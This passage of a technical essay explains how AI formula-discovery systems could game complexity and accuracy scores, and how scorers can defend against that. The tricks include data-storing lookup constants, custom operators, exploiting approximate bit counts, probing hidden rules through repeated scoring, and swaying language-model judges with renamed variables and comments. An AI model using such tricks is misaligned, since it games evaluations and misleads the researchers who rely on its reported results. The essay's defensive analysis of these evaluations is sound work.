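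K_U(D) ≤ K_V(D) + c

for every D. The constant is the length of a program in U that interprets V. Putting this interpreter in front of any V program turns it into a U program.

This result, the invariance theorem, is reassuring for very long records because c stays the same while the record grows. But c may be thousands of bits, and the damped oscillation saves only 621 bits over the raw readings. A system that chooses its own language can also make c as large as it needs. It could add a one-symbol instruction that prints the 100 readings, and the whole record would then take only a few bits. The theorem still holds because the interpreter for this language has to contain the readings.

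ESR's scoring formula has a gap of this kind. Its k·log n term depends on the number of nodes, k, and the number of different symbols, n. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that the receiver would technically need each formula's operator list in advance, but they don't count the bits needed to send it. For g(x), which has two nodes and two different symbols, the term comes to only 2 bits, and the definition of g adds nothing because it is part of the list. In ESR the user fixes the operators before the run, so the search can't exploit this, but an agent that writes its own settings could.

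Counting only the symbols in use also makes repetition cheap. When Desmond and colleagues searched for the energy curve that could have driven the universe's earliest expansion, the shortest description belonged to

exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))).

Its six nodes use only three different symbols, so they take about 9.5 bits to encode. The formula really is short in this language, with no hidden complexity, but Desmond thinks it is unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory. Measuring complexity in bits doesn't by itself solve the problem of nested functions.

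### Learning the language from existing formulas

A code can instead give short codewords to the patterns that scientists use most. Since a formula of probability P takes −log₂ P bits, choosing a code means choosing prior probabilities, which are set before the data arrive. Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian machine scientist*, learned theirs from a large collection of mathematical expressions. The probability of a formula m is proportional to

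exp[−Σ (αₒ·nₒ + βₒ·nₒ²)],

where nₒ is how often the operator o appears in m. The values of α and β make the average use of each operator, and its variation between formulas, match the collection. In bits, each operator has a price set by α and a surcharge for repeated use set by β.

This prior doesn't depend on how the operators are arranged. Bartlett and colleagues (2023) point out that sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)) and sin(x₀) + sin(x₁) contain the same symbols and take the same number of bits, although a physicist would expect the second far more often. They therefore used 161 scientific equations to learn how likely each symbol is below a given parent in the expression tree. A sine directly inside another sine is rare in science, so it takes more bits under the new prior.

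The learned prior greatly changed the cosmological results. For 1,590 supernovae, the shortest description under the plain code was θ₀·xˣ, where x is 1 plus the redshift. With the learned prior, formulas containing xˣ dropped out of the top four, and the Friedmann equation rose to fourth place even though it wasn't among the 161 equations. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) made the same replacement for the early universe, using a collection of published theories. The quadruple exponential lost first place to formulas such as θ₀·(θ₁ + log(φ)²).

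The results were mixed on five artificial test functions with added noise. The plain code always identified √x, while the methods with the learned prior often ranked it third, probably because general powers are more common than square roots in the 161 equations. The learned prior needed fewer readings to find the right formula for 213.81·(1 − exp(−0.547·x)), which resembles many scientific laws.

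A prior of this kind can fix the language before the data arrive, as the bound requires. It also favours established ideas. According to *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, any prior makes some wrong formula the most plausible at the start, and only data can correct this. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo argue that enough data always will, provided the true formula has a prior probability above zero, because the evidence from the fit grows with the number of readings while the prior stays the same.

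A system that knows the prior could still exploit it. The model of parents and children covers only one step at a time, so a long formula assembled from common pairs can look ordinary even if no scientist would write it. Bartlett and colleagues describe a related weakness in the method and suspect it explains one of their odd results. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey, adds that they tested the prior only on a limited list of formulas. Formulas written to score well would be a much harder test.

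### The shortest description can't be computed

Even with a fixed language, no scorer can calculate, for every record, the length of the shortest program that prints it. If some program could, someone could use it in a second program that goes through all possible records in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is at least a billion bits long. The second program would contain the first plus a few extra lines, so it would be far shorter than a billion bits. But it would print a record that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

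A restricted grammar avoids this impossibility but still requires a search. With eight symbols and up to 10 nodes, ESR generates 5.2 million valid trees, of which 134,234 are distinct formulas. A run takes about 200 processor-hours. Desmond expects a new version to reach about 13 nodes. Faster searches can miss short descriptions. When Desmond ran ESR and five other programs on noiseless data from a bell curve, ESR found a 7-node formula for the curve, one other program found an 11-node formula, and the remaining four returned only approximations.

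These failures make formulas look more complicated than they are. If a scorer decodes an actual message and gets the readings back, a system can't make that message shorter than the shortest one in the same language that produces those readings, however well it understands the code.

### Approximations can be gamed

Most practical scorers estimate the message's length from a formula instead of writing the message out, and the estimate can be too low. For example, ESR's estimate for a constant depends on the Fisher information at a single point, the best fit. A system could store the data in the constant's digits and keep the estimate low by making the predictions insensitive to the constant at that point.

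Here is a constructed case. Assume that the grammar includes floor, and let

w = floor(θ·1024¹⁰⁰)/1024¹⁰⁰.

This cuts θ off after 1,000 binary places. The lookup formula

y = 512·sin(w·1024ˣ) + θ

reads the record from w. Since w is a staircase with extremely narrow steps, its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. The only slope that the Fisher information picks up comes from the added θ, which shifts each prediction by less than the noise. With 100 readings and noise of two levels, I is 100/2² = 25 and the best step is 0.69. A θ of 1.57 then costs just over 2 bits, including the sign, although it holds 1,000 bits of data. Without the added θ, the constant would look indistinguishable from zero, and ESR would set it to zero and expose the trick.

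The published version of ESR isn't vulnerable to this example. Its operator lists don't include floor, and it estimates the Fisher information by trying nearby values of θ, which would reveal the jumps. Desmond plans to switch to automatic differentiation, which calculates slopes exactly and would typically give a slope of zero for floor, so adding floor to that version could make it vulnerable.

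The number of bits a constant takes also depends on where its scale starts. A threshold written as the year 2003.2 takes about 9.3 more bits than the same threshold written as 3.2 years after 2000. If a preparation script subtracts 2000 from every date, the saving is real only if the scorer also counts the bits for the 2000 in the script.

Both tricks fail if the scorer builds the message. It would round each constant to the number of digits it has counted, recalculate the predictions from the rounded constants, and encode the remaining errors. In the floor example, 2 bits round θ to a multiple of 0.69, which erases almost all the stored readings. Codes that predict each reading from the earlier ones avoid sending fitted constants. Building messages takes more computation than evaluating a formula, but a scorer could use the estimate during the search and build the message only for the few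 formulas it is about to report.

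## Testing the formula on data it has not seen

A formula makes the same predictions whether its author writes out every symbol or hides most of them in a custom operator or another file. Scientists can therefore judge it by its predictions instead of its text. They withhold some measurements from the AI system during its search, then test the formula on them afterwards. This works very well for detecting formulas that store the measurements they were fitted to, but it misses several other ways of hiding complexity.

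### Fifty readings to fit and fifty to predict

Suppose the system sees only the first 50 readings of the damped oscillation, which cover five swings, and has to predict the other 50. The measurement noise is again two of the instrument's 1,024 levels. Fitting the true law to the first 50 readings determines its constants so well that the errors in them add less than one level to the typical prediction error for the other 50.

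The lookup formula also fits the first half of the readings, using a θ of 500 bits, but none of those bits encode the 51st reading. Beyond the stored blocks, its output jumps around across the instrument's whole range. Given a table of 50 entries, np.interp returns the last entry for every later reading. The errors below are root mean squares, calculated by hand.

| Formula fitted to the first 50 readings | Nodes after expansion | Typical error on the next 50, in levels |
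|---|---|---|
| Damped oscillation | 11 | 2 |
| g(x), with the fitted law as its definition | 11 | 2 |
| Damped oscillation plus five Gaussian patches | 61 | 2 |
| Resting position at all times | 1 | 80 |
| np.interp | 549, as hat functions | 165 |
| One-constant lookup formula | 11 | 370 |

Both formulas that store data do worse than a guess that the weight never moves. The custom operator, g, passes because it computes the true law, and the patches pass because each one affects only one reading in the first half.

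### Paying for each prediction

The prequential code turns this kind of test into a number of bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the principle to Dawid's work of 1984. A sender and a receiver first agree on a learner, meaning a procedure that uses the earlier readings to give a probability to each possible value of the next one. They then go through the record one reading at a time:

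1. Both run the learner on the readings that the receiver already has.
2. The sender transmits the next reading in a code based on the learner's probabilities. A value with probability p takes −log₂ p bits.
3. Both add the reading to their data and start again.

The total length is

L = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Unlike a two-part code, this message contains no constants, because the receiver can fit them to the same earlier readings.

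Suppose the learner fits the damped oscillation. It can't determine three constants from fewer than three readings, so the first three readings take 10 bits each. After that, each reading takes about 3.05 bits for the noise, plus a little more while the constants are still uncertain. The total is roughly 340 bits, about 35 more than the noise alone would take. Adding the 44 bits that specify the formula gives 384, close to the 379 bits of the two-part code.

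Storing the data saves no bits here. After 20 readings, the lookup constant holds 200 bits about those readings and none about the next. The learner's best option is to give all 1,024 levels the same probability, which takes 10 bits per reading and 1,000 bits in total, the same as sending the raw data. If it assumed the formula's next value was accurate to within two levels, encoding a single reading after a typical miss would take about 25,000 bits. A table that predicts each reading by repeating its latest entry saves some bits because neighbouring readings are similar, but its older entries do not improve the prediction.

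The number of bits used in learning can also serve as a complexity score. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between the curve of bits needed to encode each reading and the curve's final level. This area is about 35 bits for the damped oscillation, regardless of notation. It is zero for the lookup formula, because every reading takes 10 bits and the learner never improves. The lookup formula would look simpler than the true law on this score alone, so the scorer also has to compare total lengths, which are 1,000 bits for the lookup formula and 340 for the true law. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a similar estimate for neural networks and warns that it is not rigorous.

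The choice of learner reintroduces prior knowledge. A learner that already stores the 100 readings can predict each one with near certainty, so the message takes almost no bits. A learner that starts with g, whose constants came from the same readings, avoids the 35 bits that learning would add. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) therefore adds the learner's length to obtain an upper limit on the length of the shortest description of the data. A scorer can either count the learner's length or fix the learner before the measurements begin.

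### Between the readings, beyond them and on a new spring

The usefulness of a held-out test depends on which data the scorer holds out. An interpolation test checks a formula at points between the measurements it was fitted to. Suppose the scorer hides every second reading of the damped oscillation. A table that joins the remaining readings with straight lines reaches an R² of about 0.96 on the hidden ones. If the instrument had taken readings twice as often, the table would reach about 0.997. An interpolation test therefore hardly penalises a table when the data are dense.

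The lookup formula fails even this test. Moving half a step shifts the binary digits of θ by five places instead of ten, so the least significant half of a stored reading comes first.

Extrapolation tests the formula outside the range of the fitted data, as in the test on the last 50 readings. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one oscillator problem, the error of the program GP-GOMEA, as a fraction of the variation in the data, rose from 0.0014 inside the training range to 1.29 outside it. An error of 1.29 is worse than always predicting the average. PySR's error on the same problem grew by a factor of about four million but was still only 0.00003. The size of the error outside the range is therefore more informative than the factor by which it grew.

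Training data may give no indication of which formula will extrapolate. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) describes a problem in which many candidate formulas fitted the training data almost equally well, but their errors outside the range of that data differed by a factor of about 100,000.

A transfer test checks whether a law of the same form describes a new system once its constants are refitted. For the damped oscillation, the new system is a different weight on a different spring. The operator g fails because its constants are fixed, while the true law's constants can be refitted from a few readings. The scorer must then test the refitted law on further readings from the new spring, because a lookup constant can be refitted to any calibration data.

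*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses all these tests in SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark of 118 problems from current research. In a task on how crystals bend light, the system derives a law from data on 11 materials. For each of three new materials, the scorer then refits the permitted constants on part of the data and tests the law on the rest.

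The order of the readings matters for the prequential code too. When the sender transmits the readings in time order, each prediction is a short extrapolation. Shuffling them makes most of the later predictions interpolations, so a table can save many bits.

### Benchmarks against memorised formulas

Held-out data can't show whether a language model worked a formula out or remembered it, since the formula makes the same predictions either way. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-32B exactly recovered 17 of the 63 systems in ODEBench, a collection of differential equations. When the researchers made the variable names anonymous, it recovered only 2.

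*LLM-SRBench* was designed to make recall less useful. Of its 239 problems, 111 are known physics equations solved for a different variable. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones, such as an unusual saturation term in a chemical reaction rate. These synthetic problems include a test set outside the training range. For time series, this is the last tenth of the record.

The benchmark reports symbolic accuracy, the share of problems where the system finds the right form of equation, ignoring the values of its constants. The best system reached 31.5% on the rewritten physics equations. The study gives a figure of 28.1% for the synthetic problems, but that comes from materials science alone. When each field is weighted by its number of problems, no system exceeded about 14% on the synthetic problems.

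In *SR-Scientist*, Xia, Sun and Liu (2025) later gave a language-model agent tools to analyse the data and test its own equations. With GPT-OSS-120B, the agent's predictions were within 1% of the correct values on 63.6% of the synthetic problems, ignoring the worst 5% of predictions on each problem. Yet only 7.0% of its equations matched the true ones. Xia and colleagues left out the rewritten physics equations because the error on nearly half of them was very small after the first round, which suggested that models might still remember them.

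Li's program collects terms from 100 formulas written by a language model, then searches for the combination of up to six terms that best fits the training data. On the synthetic problems, where the language model's memory should help little, the program met a 10% tolerance in 95.3% of cases inside the training range (interpolation) and 71.9% outside it (extrapolation).

For SciLaws-Bench, Huang and colleagues measured recall directly by asking 14 models to write the best published formula for each problem from a description of its variables, without any data. Of the 118 formulas, there were 11 that every model recalled and 46 that no model did. The researchers then changed the structure of a published formula for each problem and let the models run simulated experiments to find the new law. The models recovered at least the published form in 92% of attempts for the formulas that every model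 had recalled, compared with 61% for those that none had. They recovered the complete new law in only 12–13% of attempts for both groups.

GPT-6 did best, recovering 42% of the complete laws. Finding them is much harder than reproducing a known formula, because the added structure was not in the literature.

### Equations the system never sees

Hiding the test equations as well as the test data prevents a system from preparing answers for them. In RSI-Bench's *Symbolic Regression*, an agent must write one flexible formula with up to 200 adjustable parameters. A separate program fits these parameters to ten hidden equations, using five sets of data for each, and measures R² over a wider range than the training data covers. The agent can practise on five public equations any number of times.

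Two of the five published runs scored 0.9995 and 0.999 on the practice equations, but 0.84 and 0.41 on the hidden ones. Both agents had tried many versions on the same five equations, so their practice scores were no longer a good measure of how well the formulas would do on other equations. In the run that scored 0.41, the agent had noticed that a cubic term could approximate an exponential within the training range, and removed the term. This avoided one bad extrapolation, but the formula still did not generalize.

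The benchmark limits file size and parameters, which its page presents as a defence against lookup tables. The file can still be as large as 262,144 bytes, or about 2 million bits, which is enough for 2,000 records like that of the damped oscillation. Hiding the equations does more to prevent an agent from storing answers, because the agent doesn't know which answers to put in the file.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes two benchmarks that hide the law but let the system choose its measurements. In NewtonBench, a system chooses the inputs and receives the output of a hidden physical law. A chemistry task in ActiveSciBench also hides which variables matter. Because the system chooses its measurements, it can test its formula wherever it expects rival formulas to disagree.

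### What good predictions leave open

A prediction test doesn't measure simplicity. The formulas in the two RSI-Bench runs had around 50 adjustable parameters, far too many to recognise as a single law. Large neural networks can also pass. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied the prequential code to the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits. Sending the labels without a model takes 199,000 bits, and a neural network reduced this to 4,100. Transmitting a network's weights at 32 bits each would have taken more than 8.6 million bits. The short code is evidence that the network predicts well, but it doesn't provide a readable formula.

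A scientifically wrong formula can also predict well. In a nuclear-physics task in SciLaws-Bench, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models that had worked on the same task. The model with the better fit on held-out data also did better on a list of scientific requirements in only 53.6% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

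*LLM-SRBench* found a strong link between symbolic accuracy and extrapolation, but it compared averages for whole systems. Similarly, in SciLaws-Bench, models with better average predictions on real data recovered more of the hidden laws, with a correlation of 0.83. Across individual tasks, however, the correlation for GPT-6 was only 0.06. A system's good average is therefore weak evidence for any one of its laws. The low figure doesn't show that prediction is useless for judging a particular formula, because the two scores come from separate runs, one on real data and one on a simulator.

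A correct law can fail a test outside its range. For laminar flow in a pipe, the friction factor is 64/R, where R is the Reynolds number. At R = 10,000, well above the laminar range, this law predicts 0.0064, while the turbulent rule gives 0.032. The failure shows where the law stops applying, and a scorer that rejected the law because of it would discard a correct formula. Researchers should therefore state a formula's intended range before the test, since a system that chose the range afterwards could exclude every failure.

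Held-out data also become less useful with each test, because every reported score reveals a little about them. The scorer therefore has to limit the number of tests.

### Combining prediction with size

We still need a size score to separate formulas that predict equally well. In the table at the start of this section, the true law and its patched version both have a typical error of two levels, but the true law has 11 nodes and the patched version has 61. The lookup formula also has 11 nodes, but its poor predictions rule it out. The scorer has to expand g before counting nodes, because otherwise g(x) would win with two.

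One way to combine the scores is to set a minimum accuracy on held-out data, then choose the smallest expanded formula that meets it. For the damped oscillation, the scorer could require a typical error of no more than three levels. A weighted sum of error and size is riskier, because a formula could make up for bad predictions by being very short. If the penalty per node were high enough, a formula that always predicts the resting position would score better than the true law.

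The accuracy requirement shouldn't be stricter than the measurement noise justifies, or extra terms will improve the score through tiny gains in accuracy. Li tested a more elaborate kind of formula on 90 problem runs but kept the simpler kind. With the elaborate kind, the number of runs with a very small error outside the training range rose from 45 to 47, while the median formula length rose from 267 to 2,075.

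The scorer can also add the bits needed to write down the formula and its learner to the prequential code length. With the same fixed learner, the patched oscillation's extra nodes alone add 200 bits compared with the plain one, far more than five patches could save by correcting ordinary noise.

SciLaws-Bench combines its scientific checks with a test for hidden complexity. A judge model checks each submission for lookup tables, too many fitted constants and other ways around the stated limits. A submission that fails gets a validity score of zero, but its prediction score doesn't change. The 14 models each failed this check on between 0% and 9.3% of tasks, and the overall failure rate was about 3%. This appears to be the closest published evidence of formula-discovery systems hiding complexity. But Huang and colleagues don't report how many failures involved stored data rather than too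 many constants, and a failed check doesn't show that the model intended to evade the limits.

A wrong formula can still predict held-out data well and be smaller than the right one if the data cover too little. The parabola that fits the start of the first swing also predicts held-out readings from the same short period, and it has fewer nodes than the damped oscillation. To tell the two formulas apart, the scorer needs a reading from after the weight has turned back.

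## Freezing, hiding and auditing the score

Besides choosing what to count, a scorer's designer must decide when the rules become final, who may read them, how often a system may request its score, and whether a human or model judge has any input. These decisions change which tricks work, even if the complexity score itself stays the same.

### Fixing the rules before the data

To freeze a score, the designer publishes the base grammar, the weight of every symbol and constant, and the permitted preprocessing before releasing any data. The system then can't build the operator g from the readings it has to explain, reduce the weight of an operator it needs, or add a column like z. Freezing also keeps the language independent of the data, which the counting arguments in earlier sections require.

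The list has to be exhaustive, and the rules should forbid anything not on it. Otherwise, if the rules don't cover text strings or interpolation calls, a system can use them without breaking a rule.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) shows a partial version in practice. Its equation-discovery test gives every language model the same restricted grammar, prompt structure, evaluation program and number of rounds. This makes the comparison fair, but every model could still exploit a gap in the shared rules.

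Freezing a bad scoring rule doesn't fix its flaws. Under a frozen node count, the lookup formula sin(θ/(π + x)) still has only 6 nodes, and sin(exp(sin(x))) still has 4. If the rule is published, a system can also study it for weeks before the data arrive. The designer should try to game the score before freezing it.

Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, describes such a test for a different kind of score. A model reads a physics or mathematics paper up to the middle of an equation and writes a forecast of the rest. A separate language model, the scorer, then rates the forecast by how much more probable it makes the real ending. A forecaster could cheat by writing text that only cues the scorer to the right style. Ranard therefore trained a scorer on such context beforehand, to give it this advantage already, and checked whether the forecasts still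 helped. Forecasts from GPT-5.5 still helped, but those from the smaller GPT-5.4 nano did not. The test covers only one kind of shortcut, and Ranard didn't train any model to maximize the score.

The designer of a complexity score could write formulas by hand that use the known tricks and run them through the scorer. If g(x), a lookup constant or a fitted table scores better than the damped oscillation, the scoring rules aren't ready.

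### The case for and against a hidden rule

Hiding the scoring rule makes it harder for a model to plan how to game it. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to keep the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model can't see. On programming tasks, models cheated far less when they couldn't see the tests.

But outsiders can't check a hidden rule. Kommenda was able to correct a published complexity score from 65,536 to about 10⁷⁷ because anyone could apply the rules that produced it. If the rules were hidden, a similar mistake could go uncorrected for years, and researchers whose formula lost couldn't contest the result.

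A hidden rule may not stay hidden for long either. Suppose the scorer uses the combined score from the first section, and the system knows its four ingredients but not their weights. If the scorer doesn't simplify formulas, four submissions are enough:

| Submission | Nodes | Depth | Fitted constants | Nonlinear operators | Score returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x + x | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
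| a constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| sin(x) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5.5 |

The top two rows give a weight of 1 each for nodes and depth. The row with the constant then gives a weight of 2 for fitted constants, and the row with the sine gives 1.5 for nonlinear operators.

It makes more sense to publish the rule and hide the data. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition whose entrants knew the file format but not which datasets the organisers would use. The organisers simplified each formula and computed its simplicity as −log₅(number of nodes), rounded to one decimal place. Formulas with 11 and 12 nodes both score −1.5, so removing one node often leaves the score unchanged. Hiding nine nodes in g still improves the score, because a 2-node formula scores −0.4.

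### How repeated scores reveal hidden data

Hidden data also leak information if the system can repeatedly check its score on them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, picked the 500 with the strongest correlations and combined them into a classifier by voting. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples because the analyst had already used those examples to choose the attributes.

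A formula-discovery system can make the same mistake by trying thousands of extra terms and keeping those that happen to lower the held-out error.

Dwork and colleagues measure the leak in bits. If all the feedback so far fits into k bits, the system has seen one of at most 2ᵏ possible histories, so its next formula is one of at most 2ᵏ. The chance that a bad formula passes by luck then grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. This is the counting argument applied to short formulas in the section on description length, with bits of feedback in place of bits of formula.

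The bound from that section therefore shows how much feedback widens the possible gap between the true and measured miss rates. Suppose a system asks the scorer about 100 formulas and then submits a final one, and the scorer has 10,000 independent held-out readings. The last column gives the most by which the true miss rate could exceed the measured one, at 95% confidence.

| Feedback on the 100 formulas | Bits revealed, at most | Margin |
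|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.012 |
| Pass or fail, stopping after five fails | 26 | 0.033 |
| Pass or fail | 100 | 0.060 |
| Exact miss rate | 1,330 | 0.21 |

Stopping after five fails saves so many bits because only about 79 million different lists of 100 answers contain five fails or fewer. Dwork and colleagues call this method SparseValidate.

Their other method, Thresholdout, returns scores instead of verdicts. It compares a formula's average scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which the system could have computed itself. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. On the random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, although the researchers used looser settings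 than their proof requires.

Public rankings need a different design because entrants expect to see their position. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose releasing a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, so that entrants learn almost nothing from small random gains. With a margin of 0.01 and a previous best error of 0.20, an entrant whose new error is 0.195 still sees 0.20, while one whose new error is 0.18 sees 0.18.

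Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's worst error grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n for k submissions and n held-out examples. The worst error of ordinary scores can grow like the square root of k/n. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions can therefore multiply the ordinary error by 10, but it raises the Ladder's limit by only about 26%. They also prove that no method can do better than the square root of log(k)/n.

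Their simulated attack submitted random answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions, kept the submissions that scored better than chance, and combined them by majority vote. With ordinary scores, the combined entry looked much better than chance, although it still got half of the other 8,000 questions wrong. The Ladder kept the false gain small. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real contest on Kaggle, a competition website, from 1,785 submissions. The top ten barely changed. This suggests that the Ladder doesn't harm honest entrants, but it doesn't test how well the Ladder protects against overfitting, because that contest had shown little of it.

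One entrant with many accounts can get around some of this. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of held-out data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A scorer for AI systems would have to apply one limit to all copies of an agent together.

These methods protect estimates made from data, but they can't protect a complexity score, which is the same for a given formula on any dataset and so has no sampling error for noise to hide. They also don't cover predictions beyond the measured range, and neither does the earlier bound.

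### Several scores at once

A trick that lowers one score may raise another, so the designer can score each formula in several base grammars and keep the worst result. If only one grammar contains g, g(x) has 2 nodes in that grammar and 11 in the others, so its final score is 11. The grammars must all be reasonable choices, though. Adding eml to the list would raise the score of x·y from 3 to 17, and the worst result would then mostly measure how badly a formula suits eml.

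Another option is to require a good result on node count, bits and nesting together. Each one covers a gap in the others:

- The lookup formula sin(θ/(π + x)) has 6 nodes and a recursive nesting score of 256, both better than the damped oscillation. It fails on bits, because θ has to hold the readings.
- The inflation formula exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) does well on nodes and bits but has an enormous nesting score.
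- The chain of ifs for 100 readings fails on both nodes and bits.

The operator g passes all three if none of them counts its definition. Three scores with the same gap protect no better than one.

De Franca and colleagues combined accuracy, simplicity and a task-specific score by taking the harmonic mean of an entry's ranks. Suppose 100 formulas compete, and the best on each score gets 100 points and the worst gets 1. A lookup formula with 95 points for nodes, 95 for nesting and 1 for bits has an ordinary average of 64, ahead of a formula with 60 points on everything. But its harmonic mean is only 2.9, while the other formula's is still 60. If 1 were the best rank instead, the harmonic mean would favour formulas that excel on one score and fail on another.

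Ranks also depend on who else competes. A system with many entries could submit decoys whose node counts fall between those of its own formula and a rival's, which widens its lead in the node-count ranking without improving its formula. Fixed limits on each score avoid this.

The table compares four designs. "Stops" means the trick no longer gives an advantage. P marks a verdict based on proof, E one based on an experiment, and R one based only on reasoning or hand calculation. The bits column assumes the scorer builds the whole message, including definitions and preparation scripts.

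| Trick | Frozen grammar, inputs and node count | Highest node count over several grammars | Nodes, bits and nesting together | Hidden data with limited feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom operator built from the data | Stops (R) | Stops (R) | Stops (P) | Misses (R) |
| Nested functions | Misses (R) | Misses (R) | Partly (E) | Partly (R) |
| Lookup constant | Misses (P) | Misses (P) | Stops (P) | Stops (E) |
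| Table of fitted values | Stops (R) | Stops (R) | Stops (P) | Partly (R) |
| Patches for single readings | Partly (R) | Partly (R) | Stops (R) | Misses (R) |
| Formula inside an input column | Stops (R) | Misses (R) | Stops (P) | Misses (R) |
| Answers learned from repeated scores | Misses (R) | Misses (R) | Partly (R) | Stops (P, E) |

The experiments behind the E marks are Kommenda's blind searches, Boué's fit to share prices, and the simulations by Dwork, Blum and their co-authors. None involved a language model trying to lower the complexity scores of its formulas.

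No single defence in the table stops every exploit. The defences in the bits and hidden-data columns together stop all of them except nesting, which they stop only partly. Restricting nesting further would also penalise true laws such as the Gaussian.

One task in the 2022 competition tested the input-column trick. The organisers added columns that contained noisy versions of parts of the true formula, such as 0.77·x₁·x₂. A system could get a short, fairly accurate formula by adding up these columns, but it lost points for each one it used.

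### Judges inside and outside the search

A judge can notice things that no counting rule mentions. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to turn human judgement into a score. Their online survey drew on 1,000 random formulas and asked each person eight multiple-choice questions. Some asked for a formula's approximate output, others whether it stays bounded or ever becomes negative. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence, and after merging the 2,672 answers from 334 people they had 73 data points. A linear fit gave

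interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃,

where ℓ is the number of nodes, n₁ the number of operators, n₂ the number of operators beyond basic arithmetic, and n₃ how often one of those acts directly on another. The fit explains about half of the variation. Applied by hand to formulas from earlier sections, it gives:

| Formula | ℓ | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Estimated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
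| Damped oscillation | 11 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 67.1 |
| sin(exp(sin(x))) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 57.6 |
| Lookup formula sin(θ/(π + x)) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 73.0 |
| g(x) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 74.8 |

The learned score catches the nested sine, which a node count misses, but it rates the lookup formula and g(x) as easier to understand than the true law. The survey used only whole numbers up to 10 and multiples of π as constants, so nobody rated a formula containing a 300-digit constant.

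Virgolin and colleagues then used the score in an evolutionary search and compared it with minimising formula size. Among the more accurate formulas, the learned score gave a significantly lower test error on nine of 13 datasets. Its formulas were often slightly longer but used fewer functions such as sines and logarithms. They judged the formulas that the search had selected to be readable by looking at them, and didn't run a new survey.

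*Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021) addresses the gap between the surveyed formulas and the ones a search produces. In its study, 61 engineering students rated formulas from the search as it ran, and the system learned a separate interpretability estimate for each student. A person could then see a strange new kind of formula early on. But the search also adapts to that person's preferences, including any mistakes.

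Taskin, Xie and Lazebnik (2025), in *Knowledge Integration for Physics-informed Symbolic Regression Using Pre-trained Large Language Models*, put a language model's verdict into the search objective. Their system minimises

w₁·(squared error) + w₂·(node count) + w₃·c,

where the weights add up to 1 and c is 1 minus the average of three marks between 0 and 1. The model gives these marks for consistent physical units, simplicity and realism. The prompt includes three sample verdicts, one of which gives sin(sin(x)) only 0.10 for simplicity because of "Needless nesting".

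The researchers combined three small language models with three search programs, including PySR, and tested them on simulated data from a falling ball, a harmonic oscillator and a damped electromagnetic wave. PySR's R² on the wave rose from 0.88 to 0.99 when Mistral 7B's verdicts were added, and the formula had the same structure as the true one.

These results are weak evidence that the model was judging physics. All three laws are in textbooks, and four of the eight prompt versions included the true equation. Some of the best results came from prompts that omitted it but described the variables and the experiment. But for the prompt without context, the reported averages over all three cases are identical to the figures for the falling ball alone, which suggests an error in one of the tables. No expert checked the verdicts, and Taskin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have been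 rewarding something as simple as length.

A judge used during the search can be gamed because the search keeps the formulas that the judge overrates. A population of 100 formulas over 50 generations, the size Taskin and colleagues report, needs about 5,000 ratings. If the formulas are equally good and the judge's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner is the formula with the largest error in its favor, about 3.7 standard deviations above the average. If the judge rates only ten finalists, it overrates the winner by about 1.5 standard deviations. Rating a single finished formula introduces no such bias.

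A system could deliberately exploit the weaknesses of language-model judges. Ranard lists shifting standards, a preference for certain styles, and the risk that the text under review may steer the verdict. PySR can't write persuasive text, but a language model could try to sway the judge by renaming g "damped_displacement" and adding a comment about energy conservation. The scorer should replace all names with neutral symbols and remove comments before passing the formula to the judge.

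In the 2022 competition, an infectious-disease expert rated one finished COVID-19 forecasting model for New York from each method, on a scale from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The ratings came after the searches had ended, so no search could react to them. If the organisers ran the contest every month and published the ratings, the ratings would become feedback, and entrants could start to tailor their models to the expert.

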